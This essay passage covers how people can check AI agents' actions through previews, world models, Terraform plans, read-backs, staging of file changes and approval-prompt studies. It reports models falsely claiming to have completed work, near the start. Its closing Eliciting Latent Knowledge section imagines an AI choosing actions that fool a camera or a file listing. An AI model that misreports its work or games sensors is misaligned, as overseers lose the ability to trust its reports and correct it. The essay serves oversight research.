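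The comparison with a lamp is weakest when it comes to training, because developers train models on ratings of their work, while nobody adjusts a lamp to make operators happier with what it shows. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if a grader sees a convincing summary and can't check the work behind it, training may reward claiming completion as much as actual completion. Admitting partial work might even earn a lower rating. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

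If that explanation is right, a persuasive report is poor evidence of good work, because training has favoured persuasive reports whether the work was good or bad. A customer-service company would learn more by reading back the refund record and showing it to staff next to the agent's message.

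## Previews of what an AI system will do

Reading back a refund record shows staff what an agent has done, while a preview lets them check an action before the agent takes it. The preview combines a record of the present state, such as a list of files or a camera image, with the proposed action and a prediction of the result. The prediction comes from a *world model*, the part of the system that predicts what will follow from an action. A robot's world model may be a neural network that generates video of the next few seconds. For an office agent, it may be only a language model's general knowledge of what commands do.

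As explained earlier, the record or the prediction can be wrong, or the agent may do something other than what it showed.

### Terraform's plan

Terraform, a program made by HashiCorp, sets up servers, databases and networks to match a configuration written by an engineer. It keeps a record of the objects it manages. According to *terraform plan command*, a page of HashiCorp's documentation, Terraform prepares a preview by comparing this record with the configuration and listing the changes that should make the real objects match the configuration. By default, it first reads the real objects to update its record.

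Suppose Terraform's configuration and its record both list three servers, but someone has deleted one by hand. Terraform checks the real servers, finds two and proposes to create another. If an engineer skips that check to save time, Terraform compares the configuration with the outdated record and finds nothing to change. HashiCorp warns that skipping the check can produce an "incomplete or incorrect plan".

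Even an accurate plan can become outdated as soon as it is made. HashiCorp advises teams that review an early plan to check the final one before applying it, because other changes may have altered its effect. Terraform locks its record of the infrastructure while it works so that two engineers can't run conflicting commands, but the lock doesn't stop someone from deleting a server through the cloud provider's website.

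Terraform guards against carrying out the wrong action by letting an engineer save a plan to a file and apply exactly that plan later. Its developer, HashiCorp, guarantees that the changes Terraform applies will match the approved ones, even on another machine or at another time. The guarantee doesn't cover the consequences of those changes, which may be different if, for example, a server becomes busy after an engineer saves a plan to replace it.

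### A deletion planned from an old listing

In this invented example, one preview contains all three errors. An office worker asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. At 9:40 the agent lists a folder called "Old exports" and finds 40 files. It then works on something else. At 10:00 it asks for approval with this preview: "Delete the folder Old exports (40 files, 2 GB). The files will go to the recycle bin. No other program uses them."

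A colleague saved three more files in the folder at 9:50, so the listing is out of date. The world model predicts that the files will go to the recycle bin, as they would on the worker's own computer, but this drive deletes them permanently. The agent's command also lacks quotation marks around the folder's name, so the computer will read "Old" and "exports" as two names and delete a different folder, called "exports".

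Real agents make such mistakes. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, misplaced quotation marks made a command wipe an entire drive. In another, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover the data, 40% described permanent loss of at least some of it. People are more likely to report serious losses, so the share among all such mistakes is probably lower.

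### Measuring the starting state again

The simplest way to fix the outdated listing is to list the folder again before showing the preview. The worker would then see 43 files and could ask about the new ones, but would still not see that the recycle bin is missing or that the command is faulty. Listing one folder again takes a moment and doesn't require the worker's attention, but reading thousands of cloud objects can cause a noticeable delay.

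The surrounding software should check an agent's planned actions against the actual state, because the agent may not. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that when four models planned sequences of 2 to 30 actions, agents that could inspect the state beforehand did not do so and committed to impossible actions. It recommends a validator, a program that blocks any action whose preconditions do not hold.

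If the worker takes five minutes to approve, the new listing will be out of date too. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines this problem in automated systems where a language model approves each action. The system keeps changing after the approval, so an approval that was right when given can be wrong when the action runs. In the deletion example, the software could list the folder again just before deleting it and go ahead only if the contents still match what the worker approved.

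The screen can change in the few seconds between when an AI agent looks at it and when it acts. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer from screenshots. They cite an average gap of 6.51 seconds between looking and acting on one set of desktop tasks. They added a small model that watches the screen and cancels an action if its target has disappeared or been covered. The model also interrupts outdated reasoning and shortens unnecessary waits. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, it raised a large agent's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%. They measured the three functions together, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from checking the screen just before each action. False alarms waste time, because the agent discards a sound action and repeats the step.

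### Labels, gaps and disagreements

The worker's preview presents every statement in the same way, although only the number and size of the files come from a measurement. Labels would show the difference:

| Item | Label | Source and age |
|---|---|---|
| The folder holds 40 files, 2 GB | Measured | Listing from 9:40, 20 minutes old |
| Delete the folder | Command | Not yet sent |
| The files will go to the recycle bin | Predicted | No earlier deletion on this drive |
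| No other program uses the files | Assumed | Not checked |

The labels give the worker a reason to ask about the recycle bin and the other programs. They don't correct a false measurement, and few people would notice the missing quotation marks even if the table showed the full command. An ordinary program should assign the labels using a log of the agent's actions, because an agent that can falsely report success can also label a guess as a measurement.

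Labels take time to read, and a warning based only on a measurement's age would often be false. If colleagues change the folder about once in an eight-hour day, at random times, the chance of a change in the last 20 minutes is only about 4%. If they change it every ten minutes on average, the chance is about 86%. It is usually better for the software to measure again than to warn the worker that a measurement is old.

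When a preview reads "No other program uses them", the agent may have searched and found nothing, or it may never have searched. The silent stall warning on Air France 447 was ambiguous in the same way. A clearer preview would read "not checked", or "nothing found in the settings of 12 programs, checked at 9:58". This wording would reveal a missing check, but not a search in the wrong place.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that classes each action an agent proposes as allowed, a violation of the user's instructions, or, when evidence is missing, unknown. In 120 test cases with a violation, it detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. If it had treated missing evidence as a sign of safety, it would have missed 13. When the software blocked every unknown action, an agent completed 77% of its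 legitimate tasks with part of the record missing, compared with 83% with a full record.

A preview can also show when two sources disagree. Suppose the drive's summary, one minute old, counts 43 files while the agent's listing shows 40. As with the two vanes on the 737 MAX, the difference doesn't show which source is wrong, but here the newer count is more likely to be right. The comparison fails if both numbers come from the same stored listing, and it gives a false alarm if only one source counts hidden files. In the juice-factory experiments, a mismatch warning didn't help people much, so the software should first measure again and involve the worker only if the difference remains.

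### What people do with a plan

These checks help only if the person approving the action uses them. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, and some could correct the agent as it worked. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

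Three of the original plans were flawed and three were correct. Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan and 81% to 97% trusted each correct one, an average of about 87% for both kinds. Their trust therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it was no better evidence that a plan was correct than the command light was that the valve was closed.

Some of this trust was justified, because two of the flawed plans often led to the right result anyway. The third, for a currency exchange, never did, because it put two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them. Even so, at least 80% of the participants who could not edit this plan trusted it.

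Editing raised the success rate of the currency plan from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it lowered the average quality of all three correct plans. When participants could edit the correct plan for setting an alarm, the success rate fell from about 92% to 79%. Taking part in both planning and execution also increased their mental load.

In the travel task, the plan was correct, and 81% of the participants who could not edit it trusted it. But the agent usually chose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying out the plan. Only 6% of fully automatic runs succeeded, compared with 23% when participants could correct the agent at each step. The agent used GPT-3.5, an old model, so current agents should fail less often, but people may be no better at spotting the failures that remain.

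Many products show people less than these plans do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line. Fuller previews mostly accompany file edits. Many users also don't read the prompts carefully. Of the 16 users of AI agents screened for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three did, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts.

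The user study by Hossain and colleagues tested what a better prompt can achieve. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the command look fine, and only the file's history shows the problem. The study gave each of four prompts to 20 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests:

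| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact command | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Exact command, user's instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The full log and the stated consequence contained the same facts, so the last two rows differ only in how those facts were arranged. The difference favours stating the consequence, but with so few people it could be due to chance. The statements were also always correct, which a real monitor could not guarantee. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than most workers would see, and people who rarely see a bad request may check less carefully.

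For the deletion, the preview could show "3 files added since the agent looked" directly above the approval button, where the user is likely to see it. At Davis-Besse in 1985, the flow monitor was on a wall away from the operator's panel, and he did not look at it. A small, specific warning is also more likely to work than a general request to be careful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that made a visible check fail. They fixed only 28 of the 71 mistakes that passed the check, and in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

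A clearer display can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new screen for reviewing an agent's finished work. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not noticeably more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In an earlier test, one participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart held two.

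### Reading back after each step

Unlike a check of the folder's contents, a read-back would reveal the missing quotation marks. After the command runs, the software lists the whole drive, finds "Old exports" still there and "exports" gone, and stops the agent before its next step. If it listed only "Old exports", it would detect that the command had failed but not that "exports" was gone. Each read-back causes a short delay and may give a false alarm if a colleague changes something at the same moment.

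In this case the read-back comes after a permanent loss. The agent could limit the risk by creating and deleting a test file before it deletes anything important. If the test file didn't appear in the recycle bin, the agent would learn that deletions on this drive are permanent.

Terraform users can check the result of applying a plan by generating a new one afterward. If the real objects now match the configuration, Terraform finds no changes to make. It can also return an exit code that means changes are present, which another program can use to stop the work.

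Software can read back every step with little effort, but people can't check every step without losing most of the benefit of an agent. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues therefore calculated when a check would save more time than it took, allowing for the work an agent must redo after an early mistake. In a test with 48 people, the resulting schedule reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

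For files, *staging* is better still. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent works as if it had already made the changes, while the original files stay as they were. The worker would see in a list of changes that "exports" had been deleted, and could reject the deletion. The list records what the command did in the staged version, so the worker no longer depends on a prediction of its effect.

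In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents with this file system noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The tests didn't measure how often real users would have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the ordinary system and interrupted users less. But staging covers only changes to files, so it can't undo sending an email or reading a password.

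### Comparing previews with outcomes

A log of previews and read-backs shows how far to trust the next preview. Suppose an agent has predicted "the files will go to the recycle bin" 304 times, and was right in all 300 deletions from people's own computers but wrong in all four from shared drives. Its overall accuracy of almost 99% would mislead someone deleting files from a shared drive, so the log needs to separate the conditions that affect the result. The log takes little of the worker's attention, but it can't help with the first deletion on a new kind of drive, and a new model may need a new log.

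Robotics researchers can check a world model's predictions by carrying out the same action in the model and on a robot. *PlayWorld* (2026) did this for a range of robot control programs, with 20 real trials each, and found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates. *DreamTrue* (2026) used a conventional simulator as its reference and reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The world model it improved on tended to show failed grasps as successful.

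A world model can predict the overall success rate accurately without giving useful previews of single actions. If 40 of 100 attempts fail and the model predicts failure for 40 attempts chosen at random, its predicted success rate is right. But it predicts success for about 60% of both the failures and the successes, so its predictions don't help tell them apart (the likelihood ratio is 1). *WorldFailBench* (2026) finds, across seven world models, that a model can match overall success rates without correctly showing how the robot fails.

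In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested individual actions. They altered recordings of successful robot movements, for example by making the gripper let go too early, and ran them in a simulator to see which failed. On one set of tasks, a world model trained in the usual way predicted success for 80% of the failures and 69% of the successes. It was about 1.15 times as likely to predict success for an action that failed as for one that succeeded, so a preview of success was no reason to trust the action.

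They then trained the model on altered movements and their actual results. It now predicted success for 30% of the failures and 62% of the successes. The ratio fell to about 0.49, so a preview of success roughly halves the odds of failure. But the share of successful movements wrongly predicted to fail rose from 31% to 38%. Three other models trained the same way predicted success for up to 43% of the failures.

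On a real robot arm, a world model adapted only on successful examples produced success-like predictions for 65 of 71 failures, according to an automated measure of image similarity. This measure gave higher counts than people did. In a separate set of 15 failures, it counted 13 predictions as success-like, while most human raters counted eight. After the new training, the measure counted six and most raters counted none.

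World models may predict success too often because they are trained mostly on successful examples. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that was given a written prompt in which a robot tries and fails to lift a milk carton. The model generated a video of the robot lifting it cleanly. *ProWorld* (2026) addresses another source of error. A robot's control program needs data on the arm's position as well as images of it. If the simulation supplies the last command as the arm's new position, the program will proceed as if the arm had moved as instructed. *ProWorld* predicts the position instead.

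Logs from ordinary use capture previews that were too optimistic but, unlike these experiments, miss most false alarms. If the worker rejects a deletion because the preview predicts trouble, nobody learns whether the trouble would have occurred. Staging some of the rejected actions would help fill this gap.

### When a correct forecast hides the facts

A preview counts as correct in a log if a later measurement matches it. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why a match may not be enough. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each, and chooses one whose predicted picture looks good to people.

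Some of these sequences may be too complicated for people to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both produce the same camera image. In the second case, the world model can predict that image perfectly, and a read-back from the camera will match the prediction, even though the diamond is gone.

In a simpler version of the deletion example, the agent chooses its actions by how the folder will look afterwards. It could move the files to a hidden folder and correctly predict that "Old exports" will appear empty. A new listing would match the preview, but the move would free no space. Measuring free space would reveal this, because the measurement doesn't depend on the listing.

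Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find a plan that makes all the sensors give misleading readings, and people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. They would prefer to ask the system what it knows, since its world model must in some sense represent the theft in order to predict the picture in front of the camera.

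It is hard to train the system to answer accurately. People can train a *reporter*, an added part that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", on cases where they know the truth. One reporter might translate what the world model represents into human terms. Another might predict what a person would conclude from the video and give that as its answer. Both give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly, so training on those cases can't select the first over the second. They differ when the video is misleading, which is when the answer matters most. If people mislabel some of the training cases, training even favours the second reporter.

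This thought experiment describes the worst case and doesn't show that current agents choose actions to fool sensors. It matters most for systems that search for actions whose predicted picture looks good. An agent that is only working from an old listing has no hidden knowledge to reveal, and a new listing will correct its beliefs.

### Effects the world model leaves out

A preview can't show an effect that its world model leaves out, because no sensor can replace the prediction. For example, a customer may have a web link to one of the 40 files, while the agent's world model covers files, disk space and programs but not links. The preview could have a fresh listing, correct labels and an exact command, and the customer would still lose the file. The preview wouldn't mark links as "not checked" either, because nobody thought to include them. A log would help only after someone had complained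 and connected the complaint to the deletion.

A mistake does less harm if people can reverse the action. The agent could move the folder to a holding area for 30 days, so that the worker could restore the file if the customer complained in that time. This would not help with a program that needs the file once a year, and it would delay freeing space on the drive, the purpose of the task, by a month. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, suggests showing in the approval prompt whether an action is recoverable. Prompts for irreversible actions could carry stronger warnings or require a second confirmation. In the deletion example, that label would have to come from a check of the shared drive, because the agent wrongly predicted that the files would go to the recycle bin.
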